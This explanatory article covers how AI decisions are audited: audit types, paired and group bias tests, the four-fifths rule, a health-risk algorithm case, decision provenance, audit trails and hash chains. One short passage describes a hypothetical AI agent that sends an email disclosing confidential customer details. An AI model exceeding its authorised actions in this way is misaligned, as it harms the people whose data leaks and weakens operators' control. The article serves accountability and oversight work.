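# Auditing AI Decisions: Records, Explanations and the Prevention of Wrongful Actions

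## What it means to audit AI decisions, and how an audit could prevent a wrong

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, its decisions or the people who operate it against a stated standard, carried out by someone able to report a failure. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who gets credit, housing, welfare payments or a job, and the people affected often cannot see how a decision was made. The idea of auditing these systems comes partly from finance, aviation and medicine, where inspectors have long compared records with rules, and partly from social science. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how researchers have for decades run "audit studies" to measure discrimination in housing and employment. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes the usual design, in which two testers who are closely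 alike except for one trait, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and the researchers compare how the landlord treats them over many such visits.

AI auditing has spread faster than agreement about it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations working in or near AI auditing, and reported few widely adopted standards and little consensus on how to conduct an audit. New York City had already passed a law requiring audits of automated hiring tools.

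### A refused loan

Suppose a person applies for a loan. The lender's model estimates the probability of repayment at 0.25, and the lender refuses because it requires 0.50. One of the model's inputs, a late payment, belongs to another person with the same name. If that input were corrected, the same model would estimate 0.55 and the lender would approve the loan.

The refusal is wrong by the lender's own rule, applied to the true facts. This is so whether or not the applicant would have repaid, since an estimate of 0.55 still leaves a 0.45 chance of default. The judgement does depend on the threshold. If the correction had raised the estimate only to 0.45, refusing would still have followed the lender's rule, even though the lender held false information about the applicant. The model also shows no sign of a fault, since it gives an acceptable answer once it has the right data.

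### Audit, traceability, explanation, auditability

Traceability is the ability to link an outcome back to the data, model version, settings and people that produced it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls for the record to cover how and why the system was created as well as its mechanical history. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a given outcome, in terms its recipient can use. A system and the organisation around it are auditable when an auditor can obtain enough trustworthy evidence to support a verdict. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, stress that a system can be auditable whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, add that the goal of auditability is accountability, meaning that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and, if it did not,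 who was responsible.

Each of these can exist without the others. The lender may hold a complete trace of the refusal and tell the applicant nothing. It may send a letter naming the late payment as the main reason but have no record of where it got that information. It may keep its files ready for an audit that never takes place. A journalist with no access to the lender's files may still audit it by submitting matched applications and comparing the answers, even if the lender has done nothing to make itself auditable.

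Not everyone would call the journalist's work an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word for examinations in which the auditor has formal access to the system. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, include outsiders' tests if they are independent, assess a specific target against stated expectations and aim at accountability. The broader definition is more useful here because the narrower one would exclude much of what journalists and academics do.

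A decision with a good trace can still be bad. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, a paper about software releases, Azarang (2026) separates the question of how things relate from the question of whether the evidence available at the time justified the step. Only the second question can be answered "no". In the loan case, every link from the refusal to the late payment, and from the payment to its source, may be accurate, but someone still has to check whether the payment was the applicant's.

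### From choosing a standard to checking the repair

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into discovering possible harms, identifying standards, analysing performance and communicating the result. Kun sets out seven stages and points out that none of them covers changing the AI system afterwards. An audit meant to prevent wrongs has to continue after the report. Its steps are choosing the system and the standard, obtaining evidence, testing, reporting, correcting, and checking again.

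What an audit finds depends heavily on what the auditor chooses to examine and which standard they apply. The standard may be as loose as a company's list of AI principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. An auditor who tests the lender's model for predictive accuracy could pass it without finding the refused applicant's problem. Checking whether each of the lender's decisions rests on accurate data about the right person would give the auditor a chance of finding it.

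Evidence can include documents, logs, code, interviews and the system's answers to test queries. Nian and colleagues give three possible results when an auditor checks a machine-readable rule against a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable because the record lacks a necessary field. If the lender stored "late payment: yes" without identifying details, the auditor may not be able to tell whose payment it was, even if the log has many other entries.

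Testing may mean rerunning a single decision with a corrected input or comparing approval rates across groups. The report must then reach a determination, such as pass or fail. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires this of an effective external audit because the people who rely on the audit cannot otherwise act on it. If the provider (the organisation that builds an AI system) and the deployer (the one that uses it on people) are separate, the auditor also needs to say which of them must act.

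*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the last two steps in unusual detail. It proposes that each finding that calls for repair come with a deadline and an executive responsible for the work. When the executive believes the work is complete, the auditors return to verify it, and the restrictions imposed by the audit are lifted only after they have done so. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted a similar check when they tested generative AI, so that they could repeat the same attack after a fix and see whether the system still failed. Finding the attack takes exploratory work, but repeating it takes comparatively little effort, so a successful audit can provide a test for every later version.

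To correct the error, the lender must reconsider the applicant's loan and repair whatever process attached a stranger's payment to the application. If an auditor rechecks only the loan, the same error could affect other applicants with common names.

### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine its system. Raji, Smart and colleagues, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), argue for internal audits because employees have access before launch to training data and intermediate models that outsiders usually cannot see. They still want the auditors to be separate from the engineers who built the system. But companies seldom publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone acted on them.

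In a commissioned audit, the audited company selects and pays a contractor to do the work. The contractor may get good access, but the company may control what the public learns about the findings. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe the case of HireVue, a candidate-screening company that hired an outside firm to audit it. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to a longer history, outside AI, of auditors compromised because the companies they audited chose, paid or employed them.

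Independent auditors, including journalists, academics, regulators and civil society groups, have no contract with the company they audit. They can choose targets that a company would never volunteer, but they also have the most trouble getting access. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against auditors who criticise them.

Authors use different labels. Many refer to first-, second- and third-party audits, while Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", so their term also covers commissioned audits. Some proposals try to combine the advantages of different types of audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for third parties with deep access to confidential information to verify the safety claims of leading AI developers, arguing that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work.

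### A mistake, a pattern and an unauthorised action

People who call for audits have different wrongs in mind, and evidence that exposes one of them can leave another invisible.

The loan refusal is a mistake about one person, so it barely affects aggregate figures. If the lender decides 10,000 applications a year, reversing this refusal changes its approval rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. To find the mistake, someone has to compare this applicant's data with the facts.

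By contrast, a single file cannot reveal a pattern that disadvantages a group. ProPublica's journalists analysed a risk score that American courts used to predict reoffending, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. To find this difference in error rates, they needed many defendants' files and information on who had gone on to reoffend.

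The question of whether an action was authorised is most pressing for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps. Nian and colleagues imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient points out that the email contained confidential details. Even if every statement in it was true and no group fared worse than another, the auditor has to find out what the agent was allowed to do, and who or what led it to do something else.

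These wrongs can overlap. If the lender's data supplier matches records by name alone, what happened to the applicant will happen more often to people with common names. Where a community has relatively few surnames, the individual mistakes will form a pattern of errors that affects its members more than other people.

### Four routes to prevention

An audit changes nothing by itself. It can prevent harm only through what people do because of it, or because they expect it.

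An audit can prevent a wrong most directly by stopping a system before anyone uses it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues cite Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. For this to work, auditors must test the system before launch, in conditions that resemble real use, and someone with the power to halt the project must be bound, or at least willing, to heed their findings. The audit also needs a standard that the system can fail. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied five audits of software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA samples. Under the relevant standard, laboratories are expected to restrict the software's use in light of the failures they observe. None of the five audits set such restrictions, yet all could count as compliant. Critics call this audit-washing,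 the use of a weak audit to give an appearance of accountability. Limits matter when they exist. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples lay outside the range that the laboratory had validated.

A review before launch would probably not have protected the loan applicant, because the error arrived later, in the data about one person. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, observe that problems often originate outside the model, in the purposes, assumptions and organisation around it. A second possibility is therefore to catch errors early, while the system is running. The lender might compare dates of birth whenever a negative record matches an applicant by name, and delay the refusal until someone resolves any conflict. Such monitoring works only if the error is detectable, the check happens before the damage, and someone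 responds to the alert. Checking in time is hardest with agents, because some of their actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reliably undone. Occasional audits are too slow to catch errors this early. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose continuous automated monitoring alongside reviews after major changes or serious incidents.

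If the refusal does go out, the applicant can only hope to get it reversed. Contestation means challenging a decision as mistaken in order to have it overturned. It differs from recourse, where a person accepts the decision as correct and changes their circumstances to get a different one next time. An applicant told only that the estimate was too low may spend a year building up savings when they should have pointed out a mistaken identity. *The Right to Explanation* describes a real case in which a school system in Washington, D.C., used a complex proprietary model as input to firing decisions, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. For reversal to work, the person must know that a decision was made and what it rested on, have somewhere to take the complaint, and reach an official with both the authority to overturn the decision and the time to look. Even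 then, reversal only limits a harm that has already begun, since an applicant who wins after three months may have lost the house the loan was for.

The prospect of an audit may deter wrongs even by people the auditor never meets. Kun quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who wrote that many actors anticipate negative evaluations and adjust their policies accordingly. A lender that expects an auditor to sample its refusals has a reason to fix its name matching now. But the threat of an audit must be credible, and the penalty must be large enough to matter. Suppose that skipping identity checks saves the lender 10,000 dollars a year, and that it faces a 2 per cent yearly chance of an audit leading to a fine of 100,000 dollars. The expected fine is 2,000 dollars a year, so the lender still saves money by skipping the checks. Kun even says that there is no accountability without sanction.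 Respect for the procedure may also matter. Raji and colleagues cite surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to accept the results and pay in full.

### Where the positions divide

There are four competing views on where to focus effort. Those in the tradition of the social-science audit study would test outcomes across groups, because discrimination can be plain in the totals even when each decision looks defensible. Cobbe and colleagues would have organisations record the whole decision process, from commissioning a system to the consequences of its use, so that reviewers can find where it went wrong. *The Right to Explanation* holds that when people cannot avoid an institution, it owes them explanations of its decisions so that they can correct mistakes and plan their lives around the rules. The AI Now Institute,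 a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that audits place the burden on those with the fewest resources, risk entrenching the industry's power and draw attention away from stronger structural remedies.

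## The case for testing decisions across groups

Comparing outcomes across groups can expose a pattern of discrimination that no single file shows. An employer who rejects a woman may truthfully explain that another candidate had more experience. But if the employer rejects hundreds of women in a year while hiring equally experienced men, experience cannot be the whole explanation.

Auditors also don't need to understand the model to run an outcome test. Anyone who knows which applicants succeeded can test a neural network, a points table or a loan officer in the same way. The test covers the whole process, including whatever staff do with the model's score. It depends less on the audited organisation's honesty about its reasons than logs and explanations do, because the organisation produces both.

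### From landlords to algorithms

The method now used to test AI decisions across groups dates from the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) point out in *Auditing Algorithms* that when studies send testers in person, any two testers differ in more than their race, and testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. Researchers can reduce both problems by using written applications instead. In a correspondence test, they write equivalent CVs, randomly assign each a name such as Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies.

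The best-known study of this kind is by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that CVs with distinctively white-sounding names drew substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with distinctively Black-sounding names. According to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the largest study of hiring decisions before their own involved 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Such studies deceive employers and waste the time of even those who treat everyone fairly. Sandvig and colleagues report that scholars have accepted this because the evidence matters so much.

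Sandvig and colleagues apply the method to software, beginning with SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines developed with IBM. Staff at American learned that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and they set the display rules to favour the company's own flights. Travel agents and competitors noticed, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered that anyone who asked be told how the system ranked flights.

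Sandvig and colleagues doubt that disclosure of this kind would be enough for modern systems. Nobody writes code instructing a computer to discriminate against applicants who are not white. The harm may arise only when a program runs on particular data, so the code alone will not reveal it. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did, and some resorted to running it on data to see the results.

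Besides reading the code, Sandvig and colleagues describe four ways to audit a platform. Researchers can ask users to share what they saw, send the platform automated queries, create false accounts run by software, or recruit people to act as testers. The first two do not let researchers assign a trait at random, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference. False accounts allow random assignment, but Sandvig and colleagues feared prosecution under US computer-misuse law, so they thought recruited testers were the most promising option. They also noted that the purpose of audits had changed, because the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, whereas an audit of a dominant search engine investigates one company, which will probably resist.

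### The paired test

A paired test changes one attribute and compares the results. For a tool that screens job applications, it runs as follows:

1. The auditor writes a base application with everything relevant to the job and no sign of the trait under test.
2. The auditor makes two copies that differ only in a signal of that trait, such as the applicant's name.
3. Both copies go through the same version of the system, for the same job and with the same settings.
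4. The auditor records whether the results differ and which copy did better.
5. The auditor repeats this with many base applications and checks whether the differences favour one side more often than chance would explain.

If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair of inputs that differ only in the name but get different results proves that the name changed the decision. Auditors need statistics from many pairs to find out whether names associated with one group consistently lead to worse results.

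Suppose an auditor submits 200 pairs. The tool accepts both copies in 80 pairs and neither in 95. In 20 pairs it accepts only the copy with the first name, and in 5 only the copy with the second. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, excludes the 175 pairs in which both copies got the same result and tests whether chance could explain the 20 to 5 split. The statistic is (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3. If the name made no difference, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur only about one time in twenty, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 100 acceptances out of 200 with 85 out of 200 would get a statistic of about 1.5 and could easily miss the effect.

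Software has made it practical to repeat these tests whenever a company retrains its model. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to create 100 base candidates for five jobs, and then nine variants that signalled traits such as sex, age or disability. They included candidates who did not suit the jobs, so that the test could also detect whether a signal helped an unqualified person. They then ranked all the candidates with a model representative of job-matching software. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every variant. Two other measures, how far candidates moved in the ranking and the ranking's quality, gave borderline results. One of these results was for the neutral baseline, which carried no demographic signal, and this suggests that some of the others may be noise too.

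The copies in each pair should differ only in the signal being tested. If a language model adds a disability to a CV and also makes the candidate sound less competent, the comparison can't show which change affected the decision. Yashwant and colleagues therefore write the qualifications in one step and add the signal in another.

Experiments with even perfect pairs can underestimate discrimination. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out that few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. A new name leaves the applicant's school, neighbourhood and employment history unchanged, and a model may penalise a group through any of these.

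### Real decisions and the four-fifths rule

An auditor can avoid that problem by analysing decisions about real people, with their actual schools and neighbourhoods. The auditor obtains the decisions and each applicant's group, decides which outcome counts as favourable, and calculates each group's selection rate, the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. New York City's audit law for hiring tools also uses impact ratios.

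Suppose an employer selects 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of another. The impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, which is below the threshold. But a gap of this size might be luck if few people applied. In the practice that Bommasani and colleagues describe, the gap must therefore also be statistically significant, and the usual check is a pooled two-proportion z-test. Call the selection rates s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the higher, and the numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂. The auditor first calculates the selection rate for both groups together:

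p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The test statistic is then:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The numerator is the gap between the two groups' selection rates. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying selection rate. The auditor treats the gap as significant if z is at least 1.96, the same threshold as in the paired test.

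With 100 applicants in each group, p is 0.44 and the denominator is about 0.070, so z is 0.12 / 0.070, or about 1.7. With 1,000 in each group, the denominator falls to about 0.022 and z rises to about 5.4. The table adds a third employer with many more applicants and a much smaller gap.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 1.7 | No: the gap could be chance |
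| 1,000 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 2.8 | No: the gap is real but small |

Auditors need both measures because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The ratio can change sharply when numbers are small. If an employer selects five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.8, but selecting one fewer woman would lower it to 0.6. With enough applicants, the z-test will detect a difference too small to matter much. The first employer's z of 1.7 doesn't rule out discrimination. Discrimination may well have caused the gap of 12 percentage points, and the auditor needs more data to tell.

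Auditors also have to choose which decisions to pool. In their study of one vendor's hiring software, Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratios separately for each job, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job and an average over many jobs can hide it. But splitting the data leaves fewer applicants in each comparison and creates more chances of a false alarm. An auditor who makes 90 comparisons should expect four or five to pass 1.96 by chance, unless they correct for the number of tests, as Yashwant and colleagues did.

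A low ratio does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. American employers have been able to defend a selection procedure with a low ratio by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An auditor with no decisions to analyse can run labelled test cases through the system and compare error rates across groups, as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did with face-classification software in their Gender Shades audit.

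The four-fifths rule has recently lost much of its official support in the United States. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The EEOC had earlier said that rescinding the guidelines would not affect other agencies' use of them, the National Law Review reports.

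Employers may still be liable for disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argued in July that this liability would outlast the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree adds that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory, so auditors can keep using it whatever happens to the guidelines. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, reports that the EEOC also voted to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex. The agency had used this data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, and losing it may hinder the search for patterns more than the decision on the guidelines.

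### A health algorithm that passed the wrong tests

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a group test of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra-care programme automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile case by case.

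The researchers obtained risk scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients. They compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

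The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off to estimate how many people this affected. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The cause was the developers' choice to predict cost. The algorithm used insurance claims to forecast each patient's medical costs in the following year, and the health system treated expected cost as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost on average 1,801 dollars a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from care, mistrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. A model that predicted costs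 more accurately would reproduce the gap more closely.

Several reasonable checks would have missed the problem. A review of the inputs would have shown that the algorithm did not use race. For the same reason, a paired test that changed only the patient's recorded race would have found no difference. A check of the cost predictions would have found little difference either, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost 5,147 dollars and white patients 4,995. The impact ratio would even have made the algorithm appear to favour Black patients. They made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of white patients. Only a comparison with actual illness showed that Black patients' selection rate should have been higher still.

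The study by Obermeyer and colleagues complicates the claim that outcomes can be tested without understanding the system. They could measure the disparity from scores and health records alone, but they had to know what the algorithm predicted to explain the disparity and look for a remedy. They trained three models, one each to predict total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1 per cent with the total-cost model to 26.7 per cent with the chronic-condition model, although all three models predicted each of the outcomes reasonably well.

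Staff corrected little of the racial disparity when they used their own judgement. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if staff had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of risk would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

After the study, the researchers offered to help remove bias from other health algorithms for free, according to the American health-care foundation NIHCM. Kusner and Loftus used the case to argue for models of cause and effect, because a correlation between cost and illness can hide why some patients cost less.

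### Why a group test could not help the loan applicant

None of these methods would have helped the refused loan applicant. Suppose 1,000 people from the applicant's group apply and the lender approves 450 of them, while it approves half of the applicants from the group with the highest approval rate. The impact ratio is 0.90. Correcting the applicant's file would raise the approvals to 451 and the ratio to 0.902, so the lender passes the test with or without the correction.

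A paired test also misses the error. If an auditor resubmits the applicant's file with a different sex or ethnicity, the stranger's late payment remains in both copies, so the model returns 0.25 both times unless it also responds to the changed trait. Invented applicants will have no namesake with a late payment unless the auditor already suspects the problem and builds one into the test.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to apply group testing to single decisions. Barach's tool replaces the protected traits in each person's file, and their close proxies, with those of the favoured group, and flags the decision if the new score reverses it. In a test on census data, with high income standing in for a successful application, reviewers who followed the tool's ranking would have found 55 per cent of the harmed people by checking 5 per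 cent of decisions. Picking cases by group membership would have found 6 per cent. The comparison favours the tool, because Barach counts people as harmed only if this rescoring reverses their rejection. The tool would not flag the loan refusal, since a misattributed late payment is neither a protected trait nor, ordinarily, a proxy for one.

If the name-matching errors affected one community much more than others, comparing decisions across groups might reveal the pattern, but the auditor would still have to read the individual files to find out which refusals to reverse.

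## The case for recording every decision

An auditor can work out which refusals to reverse only if someone decided in advance to record the relevant facts. Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable when the organisation's records of every stage allow others to assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. In their account, the process includes people as well as software.

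### Why explaining the model leaves out too much

Much of the research on accountability focuses on making models explainable. Cobbe and colleagues accept that this helps engineers, but think it misses most of what a reviewer needs. An explanation of the lender's model could truthfully show that a late payment lowered the estimate, but it would not show who chose the data supplier, how the payment came to be in the application, or whether a loan officer looked at it before the refusal went out.

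Cobbe and colleagues take their alternative from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision generally asks whether the public body reached it properly, not whether the result was right. Officials must consider all the relevant information, ignore irrelevant information, and not rely on false information. They have no general duty to give reasons. A judge could apply these rules to the loan refusal without knowing how the model weighs its inputs, because it is enough that the lender relied on a false fact about the applicant. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the idea that a reviewer can check a decision step by step, but they do not argue that private lenders should have to meet public-law standards.

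Companies sometimes keep these steps secret on purpose. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because the third party that supplied it claimed intellectual property protection. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", where the people who build and run a system may not think to record how they chose a supplier or trained the staff. Their framework therefore lists records to keep for each of four stages. The last column applies them to the loan.

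| Stage | What to record | What it could reveal about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, impact assessments, supplier contracts and checks on suppliers | Whether anyone asked the data supplier how it matches records to people |
| Model building | Data sources, treatment of missing values, test results and discarded options | Whether the training data contained the same kind of mismatch |
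| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, versions, what staff saw and did, and what followed | Whose late payment it was, and whether an officer checked |
| Investigation | Audits, findings, repairs and disclosures | Whether an earlier complaint had exposed the same fault |

These records have to show what people actually did. The lender's manual may require officers to compare dates of birth whenever a negative record appears, but officers often don't follow the manual in practice, and only a record made at the time can show whether the officer made the comparison.

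Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant to the people who will review them, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, so they don't want organisations to record everything. Reviewers who receive too much material may fail to find what matters, and a company can deliberately overwhelm them with it. An incomplete record is also dangerous because it can lead investigators to suspect the wrong thing. If the lender logs the model's behaviour in detail but doesn't log the name matching, investigators will probably spend their time on the model.

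### Tracing the late payment

Provenance is a record of where data came from, what happened to it and where it went. Scientists use it to make their results reproducible. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes using it to hold organisations to account when data passes through several connected systems before anyone acts on it. An investigator could then work back from a decision to its inputs, or forward from a faulty input to everything it affected. The paper gives the example of a broken sensor whose readings cause disruption so far away that nobody connects the two.

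A log entry for the loan refusal might contain the following (the details are invented):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 3 |
| Application | 48213 |
| Time of decision | 14 May, 10:42 |
| Model | Repayment model, version 4.2 |
| Rule | Approve if the estimate is at least 0.50 |
| Input: late payment | Yes |
| Source of that input | Supplier's record P-7731, retrieved 14 May, 10:41 |
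| Other inputs | Income, existing debts and so on, each with its own source |
| Model's output | 0.25 |
| Human action | Officer 16 confirmed the refusal after 20 seconds and opened no source records |
| Notice to applicant | Standard letter C |
| Authority for using the model | Approval A-112 |

The most useful field here is the source of the late payment. An investigator asks the supplier for record P-7731 and finds that it belongs to a person with the applicant's name who was born in 1961 and lives in another city. The application gives a birth year of 1988. The supplier's log shows that it searched by name alone, which explains the mistake. The investigator can then search for other decisions that used P-7731, and after that for every refusal in which the supplier matched a negative record by name alone.

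Without the identifier, the investigator could only ask the supplier to search for the applicant again. That search would return the same wrong record and seem to confirm it. Even with the identifier, the investigator's search succeeds only if the supplier kept its own records and is willing to share them.

So far the log has helped only after the refusal. Singh and colleagues also want software to act on provenance during a decision, for instance by rejecting data from an unreliable source. If the supplier's data showed a match by name alone, the software could trigger a date-of-birth check before the refusal went out.

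Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture provenance. Programmers can write an application to report chosen events, but it will miss any they didn't think to include. The operating system or platform underneath can instead record all the data that passes between applications. This misses less, but it produces enormous and complicated records, and it still can't capture why an officer did something. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need a combination of the two.

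### Approvals and waivers

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) turns these ideas into a design for systems built on language models. It describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows the chatbot's guidance, and the bank's underwriters later say the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the chatbot the customer used, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved it. In many organisations, this information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails.

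The audit trail is a single time-ordered record that starts with the developer of the underlying model. The developer records the sources and licences of its training data, how it filtered the data, how it trained the model and why it released it. A bank that uses the model then records the exact model it chose and the uses it ruled out. If the bank adapts the model, it logs the data or instructions it used, the test results, and the limitations it knew about when it signed off. At launch, it records what went live, for which customers, with which settings, and who has the authority to withdraw it. After launch, it adds routine checks, complaints, incidents and what staff did about them.

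People make three types of entry. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset. A waiver allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that the company holds the right licence. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents.

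Approvals and waivers count as records because technical logs cannot show whether anyone had permission. Suppose two lenders match late payments to people by name alone. At one, nobody noticed the risk. At the other, a manager waived the date-of-birth check for three months to launch on time, and nobody restored it. Their technical logs could be identical, but the first lender needs better testing and the second needs to enforce the expiry dates on its waivers. Approvals can also help prevent wrongful actions. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk systems could require an approval in the audit trail before any launch, which software could check automatically.

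The design has three layers:

- Capture: Small programs attached to the tools for training, launching and running a model send a standard message whenever something important happens. Staff enter approvals and waivers through a separate form.
- Store: The messages go into a log to which the system can only add. Each has a time, an actor, an event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment concerned.
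- Use: Auditors check that the log is intact, reconstruct the history of one model, compare versions and export evidence. The system can log these exports too, so that others can see who looked at what.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the design is feasible. The library covers only part of the design, and they leave the question of whether an audit trail changes how people behave to future field experiments.

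### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

A lender that faces a lawsuit has a motive to edit its log. Singh and colleagues point out that this is a general problem with provenance, because the records may harm the organisations that keep them. A hash chain makes such edits detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and cryptographers design these functions so that finding a second text with the same fingerprint is infeasible. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

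fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

The library by Ojewale and colleagues uses a standard function called SHA-256 and starts the chain from a fixed word. In a simpler toy version, each entry is a number, and its fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the entry, and dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0. The third entry is the loan refusal, and an employee changes it from 25 to 45 to hide something.

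| Entry | Original content | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 48 | 86 | 86 |
| 3 | 25 (changed to 45) | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 71 | 94 | 3 |
| 5 | 83 | 53 | 16 |

If the employee changes only the entry, an auditor who recomputes its fingerprint gets 32, finds 12 in the log and knows that something is wrong. If the employee also replaces the 12 with 32, the third entry looks correct but the fourth does not, because 32 leads to 3 and the log still has 94. The employee has to replace every later fingerprint as well. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since changing 25 to 122 leaves the fingerprint at 12. SHA-256 has no such known shortcut.)

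But a computer can replace the later fingerprints quickly, so an employee who can rewrite the whole log can produce a new chain, ending in 16, in which every fingerprint is correct. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original final fingerprint, 53, kept somewhere the employee cannot reach, such as with a regulator or a public timestamping service. The auditor can also use that copy to detect the deletion of the last two entries, even though the remaining three still form a perfect chain. Ojewale and colleagues list outside timestamping as one way to strengthen a log. A lender that controls its own log needs some outside safeguard of this kind.

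The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the lender sent it. If the lender sends one every evening, an employee has until the evening to rewrite the day's entries. The auditor also can't tell from a mismatch what the original entry was, so the lender needs backups.

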